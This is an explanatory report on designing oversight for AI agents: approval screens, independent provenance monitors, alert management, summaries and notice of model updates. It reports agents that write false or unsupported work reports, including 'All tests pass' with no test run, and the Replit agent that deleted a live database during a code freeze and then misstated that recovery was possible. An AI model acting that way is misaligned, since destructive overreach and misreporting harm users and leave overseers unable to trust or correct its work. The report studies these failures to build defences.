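| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

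Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts seems to have helped further, but the evidence for that is much weaker. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the organised screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The organised screen may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, though it was somewhat faster to use.

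Participants found both fuller screens considerably more demanding than the conventional prompt. The organised one also took about 17 seconds longer per decision. That adds less than three minutes a day if the clerk reviews ten actions, but nearly three hours if the clerk reviews all 600 of the agent's daily actions.

Refusals of legitimate requests matter more than they appear to in the table, because most real requests are legitimate. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, then over 1,000 requests people using the organised screen would stop about three more unsafe actions than those using the short description, and would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That could be worthwhile if a refusal takes a few minutes to resolve and an unsafe action leaks a customer's data, but it would not be for routine edits that the office can undo.

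People who seldom meet an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests of any kind, safe or unsafe, so neither rate is likely to be the same in an office. The volunteers also had no stake in the outcome, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. The organised screen did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, with people approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and the paper suggests a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases.

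### Evidence that the agent did not write

In the paper's design, the statement of combined effect is based on a separate program's record of the agent's tool calls and their effects. The program never uses the agent's own description of its work. When the agent writes a new file after reading others, the program records the new file as derived from all of them, even if the agent copied nothing. The record therefore links report.csv to the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file.

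In a test without human reviewers, the program recognised 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and left two undecided. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it recognised 69 when the records were complete and 51 when they were incomplete.

The same program can block actions as well as describe them. When it blocked every action it classified as a violation or left undecided, one of the two test agents carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs under attack, down from 52. That agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. An office with good records could therefore let such a program block clear violations and send the clerk only the undecided cases, naming the missing evidence.

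An agent's explanation of its own request is poor evidence, although it is easier to obtain than independent evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that programming agents had written about their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Often the agent had done real work and cited a real check, but the check concerned something else. One agent reported that a repair was live and healthy based on a result for the previous version, when the new version had not yet started.

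In another case, an agent wrote "All tests pass" in its closing report, although its log contained no test run. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) use this case to argue that an interface should treat claims about results differently from claims about actions. A claim that the agent sent an email can link to the step that sent it, but a claim that the email was correct needs a link to the step that checked it. If no such step exists, the interface should mark the claim. On the clerk's screen, "goods received" should open the warehouse's delivery record, not the agent's own mention of it.

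### When the command itself is uninformative

Showing reviewers the exact action works well for an email, since most people can read a recipient and an attachment. It works less well for computer commands, whose text may reveal little about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of trouble with users' files from February 2024 to March 2026, including several examples of this problem. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing any harm from it.

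In the confirmed cases and attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and in 17% they leaked secrets such as passwords. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss. People tend to report dramatic failures they notice, so these shares don't measure how often agents do damage.

In one of the 31 reports that involved an unclear prompt, the user had to approve the command `python3 setup.py`. The command is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file setup.py, which the prompt did not show. Long commands can be just as unclear. One user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace a word in a file. The command only changed "hello" to "replaced", but the prompt contained a line of script that also tested whether the file existed and searched it for both words.

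Sometimes even an expert could not judge a command from its text. The paper gives the example of a standard build command, which assembles a program from its parts. The command looks the same even if an attacker has tampered with one of those parts. Asking the agent does not solve the problem. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

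The researchers propose showing people the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their experimental system, YoloFS, lets the agent run a command but holds every file change in a separate area. The user then sees a list of the files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can also inspect the changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, leaving it in the list for a person to recognise.

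Agents succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks both with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with it. Holding changes back does not protect secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and names the file. An office can similarly show reviewers the old and new value of every field the agent would change in its records, along with the payments that depend on that field.

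### Summaries that raise confidence without improving judgement

A trace is the record of an agent's steps shown to a person. Most agent products offer one, but it can fill dozens of screens, so a shorter version is attractive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people use traces. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

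The first study used the agent's existing trace, which participants found long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. In a food order, the log listed three items added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket on the restaurant's site held two.

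In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer followed by the agent's assumptions. People identified wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The researchers used different tasks for each kind of summary, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

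People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sequence of steps that can look sensible even when it includes an invented ticket price. The checklist let people see what the agent had failed to find, but it was the slowest of the three, and some participants felt lost without the order of events.

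The third study therefore added the checklist to the full trace, linked the two, and compared this design with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each design. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
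| Confidence when people caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new design, people found errors faster, although there were so few participants that the interval for the difference includes zero. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Worryingly, they became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the ones they rejected (last row).

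The green ticks beside the requirements may explain some of this. When the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers ticked it, because real software that relied on the trace would do the same. A reviewer could then see every requirement ticked above a wrong answer.

The screen organised by consequence carries the same risk. In that experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organised screen than with the log, but the statements they read were correct. The paper calls testing the screen with false statements a necessary next study, and nobody has done this yet. Until then, a designer should reserve ticks for requirements supported by a recorded check and use a different mark for those supported only by the agent's own statement. The screen should also show the agent's assumptions. A note saying "Youth price not found, so the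 agent estimated it" would have alerted most people to the aquarium error.

### Feeling careful and finding the fault

Reviewers still have to act on good information once they have it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a defect that those checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

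Participants readily identified the visible failures, partly because nobody could move on until the checks passed. Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), ranging from 1 of 12 on the hardest task to 9 of 12 on the easiest. The correct tasks, which had no defects, served as a comparison for how people behaved.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "careful review". The first is feeling careful, which they measured by asking people. People rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

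People also often acted carefully. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the compulsory check, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. But they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40 tasks, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35. They recognised what that evidence meant in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed the defect in 26. The other two successes came without such a targeted test.

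A review should be judged by whether it finds and corrects the fault, and that usually requires a check whose result would be different if the work were wrong. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not expose this. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but also missed the fault, because the program handled cancellations properly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes it, because the total should be zero and the program returns the full charge.

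The clerk's checks differ in the same way. If she suspects that an invoice is a duplicate, she can search last month's payments for the invoice number. Adding up the invoice's lines again wouldn't help, because a duplicate adds up as well as the original did. A screen can let her run that search with one click, and can list the office's requirements that no check has covered.

Participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to check in the second half, but they recognised defects more often. Self-rated skill in the programming language was associated with success, while experience with AI agents was not. Some of these groups had only six or seven people, so this is a modest reason for an office to choose reviewers who know invoices well over those who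 know the software well.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. The tasks were also short, the researchers had planted the defects, and reviewers may do better or worse on work they know.

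### A screen for changing a supplier's bank details

In the invented office, a person handles changes of bank details, because the only real check is to phone the supplier. The system can still gather the papers and prepare the screen the clerk uses to decide. The supplier and all the details below are also invented.

| What the clerk needs | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original request and rule | "Update supplier record 2207?" | Tuesday's email asks the office to pay into a new account. Office rule: "Call the supplier on a number we had before the request." |
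| Exact change | Field: bank account | Hallam Paper: account ending 4471 becomes account ending 9028 |
| Combined effect | Nothing | Three invoices, worth 18,400 euros in total, go to the new account at five o'clock today. On Monday the office also replaced this supplier's telephone number, after an email from the same sender |
| Evidence | Green tick: "Details match the supplier's letter" | Links to both emails, to the 2021 contract with the earlier telephone number, and to past payments into the old account |
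| What is missing | Nothing | No record of a call to the number in the contract |
| Choices | Approve or refuse | Record the call and change the account; hold the three payments; refuse and report suspected fraud |

The tick on the first screen is accurate and worthless, since a genuine request and a fraudulent one would both earn it.

Monday's change resembles the auditor case. Replacing a telephone number and calling the number on file before changing an account each look harmless, but together they would lead a conscientious clerk to call the fraudster. She can avoid this only if the screen links the two changes and shows her the older number.

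The reviewer needs the option to hold the payments because the supplier may not answer before five o'clock. Without it, she would have to either approve a change she has not verified or refuse one that may be genuine. The "change the account" button should stay inactive until she has entered the number she called, the time of the call and the name of the person who confirmed the request.

A designer can test such a screen before building the rest of the system. The test needs a few clerks who have not worked on the design and a set of realistic requests, most of them legitimate, some fraudulent, and a few with an incorrect summary. After each decision, the designer hides the screen and asks the clerk what will change if the request is approved and how they would know if it was wrong.

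The first answer should name the effect, such as "today's 18,400 euros goes to a different account". "It updates the supplier's record" fails. The second answer passes if the clerk's proposed check would give a different result for a fraudulent request. Calling the number in the contract would do so, but comparing the account number with the letter or calling the number that arrived on Monday would not. The designer should also record how long clerks take and how many legitimate requests they refuse, since a screen that makes people refuse everything would catch every fraud.

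If clerks fail the first question, the designer can reword the screen and try again. If they fail the second, rewording will help only when a useful check exists and the clerks overlooked it. When the screen lacks the evidence needed to tell a good request from a bad one, the office should stop asking for approval there and assign someone to obtain that evidence.

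## Reporting on work that runs without approval

A good approval screen helps only with actions that need a person's approval. Most of the work in the invoice office runs without it, so people learn about that work only from reports. If there are too few reports, nobody learns of a fault in time to stop a payment, but people who get too many either stop reading them or lose the hours that automation was supposed to save.

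### Sorting events by how soon someone must act

The office should sort events by how soon a person has to act, not by how serious they are. A wrong tax code could lead to a large bill, but the bookkeeper can correct it any time before the month's books close. An 800-euro payment to the wrong account may cost less, but somebody may have only ten minutes to stop it.

The table sorts the office's events into four classes. The recipients, deadlines and thresholds are assumptions, like the office's other figures.

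| Class | Event | Recipient | Deadline | Action expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interrupt now | The agent tries to change bank details, release a payment or alter its own permissions | Clerk on duty; manager if she does not answer | 10 minutes | Stop the agent and hold every payment it has worked on |
| Interrupt now | A payment is about to go to a new account, with no record of a call to the supplier | Clerk on duty; manager if she does not answer | 10 minutes, and before five o'clock | Hold the payment and call the supplier |
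| Interrupt now | The system gives no sign of life for 20 minutes, or the four o'clock summary is missing | Manager; deputy if she does not answer | Before five o'clock | Hold the day's payments and find the fault |
| Notify today | The system flags 400 invoices for review instead of about 150 | Manager | Before five o'clock | Hold payments and find out what has changed |
| Notify today | The automatic check blocks the agent three times in a row | Clerk | End of the day | Correct the rule or reject the agent's approach |
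| Regular summary | The day's totals, held invoices and unusual patterns | Manager | Daily, between four and five o'clock | Pull out doubtful payments |
| Regular summary | Expense codes the system has assigned | Bookkeeper | Every Friday | Correct wrong codes before the books close |
| Record only | The system reads an invoice and matches it to its order | Nobody | None | None; the office keeps the record for later checks |

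The last column can be used to check the others. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. If nobody can say what the recipient should do about an event, it belongs in a summary or in the records. If the response would take longer than the time available, the office needs an automatic hold, because a faster alert would not help.

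Each row names one person because shared responsibility tends to leave alarms unanswered. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 staff at three Swedish hospitals for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. Almost all felt that the whole team was responsible for the monitor alarms. One physician said that when the nurse is away, colleagues may not react because they think the alarm is somebody else's problem.

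### What an interruption costs

Much of the harm from an interruption comes afterwards, when the person has to return to what they were doing. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist. The crew handled the call, never resumed the checklist, took off with the wing flaps wrongly set, and crashed.

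McFarlane tested four ways of timing interruptions on 36 people playing a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, the computer also gave them 80 small tasks, matching shapes or colours, which covered the game while it continued.

| Method | When the matching task appeared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | At once | Promptest matching, but the most wrong matches and keying errors |
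| Negotiated | After a brief flash, whenever the player chose | Most diplomats saved, but matches done late or not at all |
| Mediated | When the software judged that few diplomats were in the air | Nearly all matches done; fewer diplomats saved than with negotiation |
| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches between tasks, but fewest diplomats saved and late matches |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general method, except where small delays in handling the interruption are critical. He called his guidelines tentative because the experiment was a laboratory game with unrelated tasks. Scheduling probably did poorly in large part because about seven matches built up every 25 seconds, and players had to finish them all while the diplomats kept falling. An invoice stays on the clerk's desk while she reads a report, so scheduled summaries should disrupt office work much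 less.

The office can use a different method for each class of event. Urgent alerts appear immediately and summaries arrive on schedule. Negotiation, where the clerk chooses when to look, suits notices that need attention the same day. For example, a small counter on her screen could show how many are waiting, and she could open them between invoices. Since people who control the timing may put things off, the counter should interrupt her as the deadline approaches.

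Mediation could hold notices back while the clerk is on the telephone. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction* reports initial results in which software that coordinated interruptions helped people return to their main task faster. But somebody has to supervise that software too. People also prefer different methods. Seventeen of McFarlane's players liked negotiation best, while nine ranked it third or last, and players tended to do better at the game with the method they preferred. An office could reasonably let each clerk choose how her less urgent notices arrive.

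### Alarm loads in industry

Control rooms have had too many alarms for decades, and engineers have set numerical limits. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' organisation, collects the targets from the main industrial standards. An operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because the operator needs about that long to assess the problem, act and see the process recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in a flood.

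Actual loads have often been far higher. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives these figures:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The recommended rate is achievable. Reising and Montgomery (2005) studied 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that about a third met it in normal operation. But an average is a poor guide to the hours when alarms matter most. At the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, a lightning strike upset the process, and alarms then arrived every two or three seconds for several hours. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that operators did not notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and caused an explosion.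 In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms.

Operators can also stop responding to alarms at rates well below the averages in the table. According to the Energy Institute, operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms that came at 300 to 400 a day before the 1998 explosions there, which killed two people. That is two to three times the recommended number.

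A few badly set alarms often cause most of the alerts. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. This cut the average alarm rate by only 26%, so some of the nine must have kept sounding. An office can start by listing its most frequent alerts each month and correcting or removing those that nobody acts on. It should also group alerts with a common cause. If a supplier's new invoice layout triggers 30 warnings, the clerk needs one message that names the supplier and links to the 30 invoices.

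### Missed alarms in hospitals

In hospitals, the share of useless alarms can become very large. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) cites an estimate that 85% to 99% of hospital alarms require no clinical intervention.

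Staff who hear so many false alarms can miss a real one. Drew and colleagues describe a widely publicised case, reported in 2010, in which monitors gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. *Alarm system safety* (2013), by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 98 reported alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Such reports cannot show how often staff miss alarms, because hospitals are more likely to report a death than a near miss.

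The Commission surveyed hospitals and found that 70% believed they managed alarms effectively, though fewer than half had a process covering the whole organisation. It later required hospitals to decide who may change an alarm's settings and who may switch it off. An office needs the same rule, or an irritated clerk may mute a warning that the manager believes is still active.

The Swedish study gives some support for keeping a separate urgent class. Its three emergency departments recorded 396,011 alarms in two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. During busier hours, the delay grew mostly for the less severe alarms, where about five extra alarms an hour added a second, compared with 128 for the most severe. Confirming an alarm doesn't necessarily mean helping the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not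 measure how many alarms were false.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Poor settings and loose sensors cause many false alarms, but even an accurate alarm produces mostly false alerts when the fault is rare. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has a serious fault, such as a fraudster's account number, and an alarm catches 90% of these faults but wrongly flags 2% of sound invoices. Among 1,000 invoices, it flags on average 0.9 faulty ones and about 20 of the 999 sound ones, so only about one alert in 23 is real.

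In general, if *p* is the share of cases with a fault, *c* the alarm's catch rate and *f* the share of sound cases it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Frequency of faults | Catch rate | Sound cases flagged | Alerts per 1,000 cases | Real alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 20.9 | 1 in 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.9 | Nearly 1 in 3 |
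| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.2% | 2.6 | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.1 | 1 in 23 |

Reducing false alarms improves the alerts far more than catching the last few faults does. An alarm that catches 60% of faults but rarely flags sound invoices gives alerts people will believe, though it misses the other 40%. Similarly, the slower stage of Anthropic's two-stage check removed most false alarms but let more overreach through. The last row shows that if faults become ten times rarer, the alarm has to flag about a tenth as many sound cases to remain as believable.

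With a 2% false-alarm rate, the clerk would get about 21 alerts in an eight-hour day, or one every 23 minutes. That rate is less than half the industrial limit, so the office could meet the standard even though 20 of the 21 daily alerts would be false.

These alerts are still worth checking. At 1.50 euros per review, the office would spend about 35 euros for each faulty invoice among those flagged, far less than a successful fraud would cost. The office should add the flagged invoices to the ordinary review queue rather than interrupt the clerk with each one, because after 20 false alerts she is likely to dismiss the next one too. It should interrupt her only for alarms that are right much more often.

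### What a summary has to contain

A summary should let its reader find trouble that triggered no alert. The manager of the invented office receives hers at four o'clock, an hour before the payments leave. One day's summary might read:

| Contents | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Volume | 1,000 invoices arrived: 915 ready to pay, 30 held for review tomorrow, 50 waiting for an order number, 5 unfinished |
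| Exceptions | Clerk reviewed 120 flagged invoices and corrected 6; automatic check blocked 1 email |
| Actions that cannot be undone | 50 emails sent to suppliers; 640,000 euros leave at five o'clock, including 4 payments to accounts changed this week |
| Cases the system could not finish | 5 unreadable scans, the oldest from Monday |
| Changes from the usual pattern | All 30 invoices from one supplier are about a sixth below their usual amounts |
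| Not checked | No person has looked at 755 of the 915 invoices ready to pay |

The entries under volume must add up to the number of invoices that arrived. If 1,000 arrived and the entries add up to 990, ten invoices are missing, and a list of exceptions would not show them. The count of arrivals should come from the mailbox that receives the invoices, because the invoice system cannot count a document it never opened.

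The line about one supplier could reveal a fault that selective review misses, such as the changed invoice layout that makes the system read the amount without tax. Thirty invoices that are all too low by the same proportion look suspicious even though no single one does, and the manager can open one scan and hold the rest before five. For this to work, the summary has to compare the day with a suitable period, such as the same weekday over the past month. People need a separate notice when the office itself has changed the model or its settings.

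The last line prevents a common misunderstanding. The clerk corrected six errors among the 120 flagged invoices she reviewed, but readers could take "six errors corrected" to mean that someone had checked every invoice. The number of held invoices is also worth tracking daily. AWS advises companies to monitor the length of their approval queues so that they notice when reviews are piling up.

### When no news is bad news

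If a program sends a message only when something goes wrong, the manager may not be able to tell a day without problems from a crash, because a crashed program also sends nothing. The hospital monitors that Drew and colleagues studied avoid this problem by reporting when they stop checking for dangerous heart rhythms. If a noisy signal persists, they suspend the checks and sound an "Arrhythmia Suspend" alarm so that staff know the patient is no longer protected.

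The office can do something similar with a regular signal, which programmers call a heartbeat. Every ten minutes, the invoice system sends the time, the number of the last invoice it finished and the length of its queue to a program on another computer. That program calls the manager if two signals in a row fail to arrive, so she doesn't have to read the 48 signals that arrive in an eight-hour day.

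The signal has to depend on completed work, because a stuck system can keep sending "running" messages all afternoon. The separate program should also raise the alarm if the last finished invoice is an hour old and 200 are waiting. It should allow for nights and holidays, when an empty queue is normal.

Summaries need the same protection. The office should send one even when there are no exceptions, and write "0 exceptions among 1,000 invoices" rather than leave the space blank. If the 4:00 summary hasn't arrived by 4:05, the separate program alerts the manager, and the payment system holds all payments until the summary exists. She doesn't have to approve the payments; if she reads the summary and does nothing, they go out at 5:00.

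Alarms about the monitoring system can be so frequent that people ignore them. In the Swedish emergency departments, about 85% of all alarms were technical, caused by presumed sensor faults such as loose electrodes. Waiting for two missed heartbeat signals before raising an alarm avoids false alarms when the network is briefly slow. Someone should also switch the heartbeat off now and then to check that the manager's phone rings.

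### Building reports from recorded events

A timely report can still be false. In July 2025, a Replit agent, which builds programs from instructions in ordinary language, deleted a live database and then misinformed its user about restoring it. Fortune (2025) reconstructs the incident from the public posts of the user, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was testing the agent and had imposed a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change, but it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him that the function for restoring earlier data would not work in this case. However, Lemkin recovered the data himself.

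Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July and part of Masad's reply and reports that Masad offered a refund. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data. The agent's claim about restoring the data and most of the detail about the freeze come from Lemkin's account, though Masad acknowledged the complaint about the freeze.

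The false claim about recovery could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

News reports also quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked" and destroyed months of work. A language model generated that statement in response to Lemkin's questions, and it does not establish why the agent ran the commands. A log of commands, a count of the records before and after, and a list of available backups would have shown what was missing and whether it could be restored. Replit's remedies included automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving the restore function.

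Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can write reports that conceal failures, and Yang and colleagues found many false or unsupported claims in programming agents' reports. The invoice office should therefore fill each line of its summary from a record that the agent cannot edit. The mail server can supply the number of emails sent, and the accounting system the number of changed records. The agent's explanation still helps readers understand why it did something, but it should appear separately, under the agent's name. If the agent reports 40 emails and the mail server shows 38, the summary should give both numbers and list the difference as an exception.

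Even a record made by a separate system can be wrong. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the failures a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The office should take each figure from a source as close to the actual effect as possible. For payments, that source is the bank's statement of what left the account, not the payment system's list of attempted payments.

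## Telling people when the system changes

A summary that compares today's invoices with last month's can mislead readers if the system has changed in between, because they assume that the same system handled both. After a few months, the clerk in the invented office knows that the system misreads faded scans and rarely makes mistakes on clean ones, so she studies the faded ones and glances at the rest. An update can suddenly make this knowledge wrong without changing how anything looks on her screen.

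A clerk may not be able to tell from the daily figures that the system has changed. If she usually corrects six errors a day and corrects only three after an update, the new version may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be making them where she doesn't look. She has no reason to wonder which unless somebody has told her about the update.

### Changes that matter to an overseer

A new model is the most obvious change, but others can mislead the clerk just as badly.

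| What changes | Example in the invoice office | What the clerk may now wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The vendor replaces the model that reads invoices | Only faded scans need a close look |
| Instructions | Someone tells the system to ignore small delivery charges | An unexpected delivery charge will still fail the match |
| Connected tools | The agent gains access to the contracts archive | The agent cannot quote contract terms to a supplier |
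| Permissions | The agent may send reminders outside the morning plan | She has seen the plan for every email |
| Thresholds | The office raises the review threshold from 1.5% to 2% | An invoice with a 1.8% risk would have reached her |
| Data sources | A new order database leaves out cancelled orders | "No order found" means that nobody ordered the goods |
| The agent's own settings or memory | The agent notes that one supplier's prices "always differ slightly" and stops reporting the differences | No report means that the prices matched |

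Changes the agent makes to the system are the easiest to overlook, because no person decided on them. For example, a note the agent saves in its memory can work like a standing rule. The office should therefore set up the program that stores its memory to log every such note.

Companies that host models can also change them without giving them a new name or version number. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 Anthropic report on faults that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Customers' programs still called the same model in the same way. In a small test of their own, the researchers found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but a model's answers also vary by chance, and they ran each prompt only three to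 five times.

An office can look for silent changes with canary cases, which are fixed test cases that reveal characteristic behaviour. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends them. For example, the office could run the same 50 old invoices through the system every morning and compare the answers with the usual ones. It first needs to repeat the test on a few ordinary days to learn how much the answers normally vary.

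### When a more accurate system does harm

The idea that an update can improve a system and still hurt the people who use it goes back to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's hypothetical example, a doctor uses an AI system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but errs on elderly patients, and she keeps following its advice about them.

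In a test of the effect, paid online workers played a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players earned four cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as misjudging all blue squares, so players could learn when not to trust it.

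Marvin started at 80% accuracy and rose to 85% halfway through the 150 rounds. When the better version made no new kinds of error, the players improved. When it did make new ones, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The payments help explain this. A player who knew exactly when the 80% version erred would earn 3.2 cents per object on average. With the same knowledge of the 85% version, she would earn 3.4 cents. But if all the new errors fell on objects where she had learned to trust the system, and she kept her old habits, she would earn 0.2 cents. People who already work around a system's errors gain little when a developer fixes them, and can lose a lot from new ones.

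The penalty was set high to imitate high-stakes work, and the gain in accuracy would have mattered more with a lower one. But the game was easier than office work in that players learned after every round whether they had been right, while the clerk may not hear about a wrong payment for weeks.

Bansal and colleagues borrowed their remedy from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. An AI update is **backward compatible** if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right. A weaker standard, for a single user, covers only the cases where she trusted the old version. Since few updates will be perfect, they also define a compatibility score:

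*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

They then trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The extra data always improved the predictions, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A program that predicted deaths in hospital scored 0.40, meaning it was now wrong in 60% of the cases it had previously got right. Developers can raise the score by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. At first this reduces accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility can reduce it a lot.

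### New errors in newer language models

Language models show the same problem. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate, the share of the old version's correct cases that flip, is 1 − *C*. *MUSCLE* (2024) found flips in updates within several model families, and more of them when the overall improvement was small, so a minor upgrade isn't necessarily safe. The paper also describes an add-on for the new model that reduced the flips while mostly preserving the improvement, but an office that rents its model usually can't train one.

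In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model that graded how relevant a text was to a search query. They then compared the models' grades with human ones. With one set of instructions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the texts that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

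Instructions that worked well with one version could also fail with the next. On one set of queries, when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with people fell from 56% to 36% under a direct grading prompt but rose from 39% to 45% under a prompt that first asked a series of questions about the text. An office therefore has to test the new model with its own instructions, because a vendor's benchmark cannot show how the model will perform with them.

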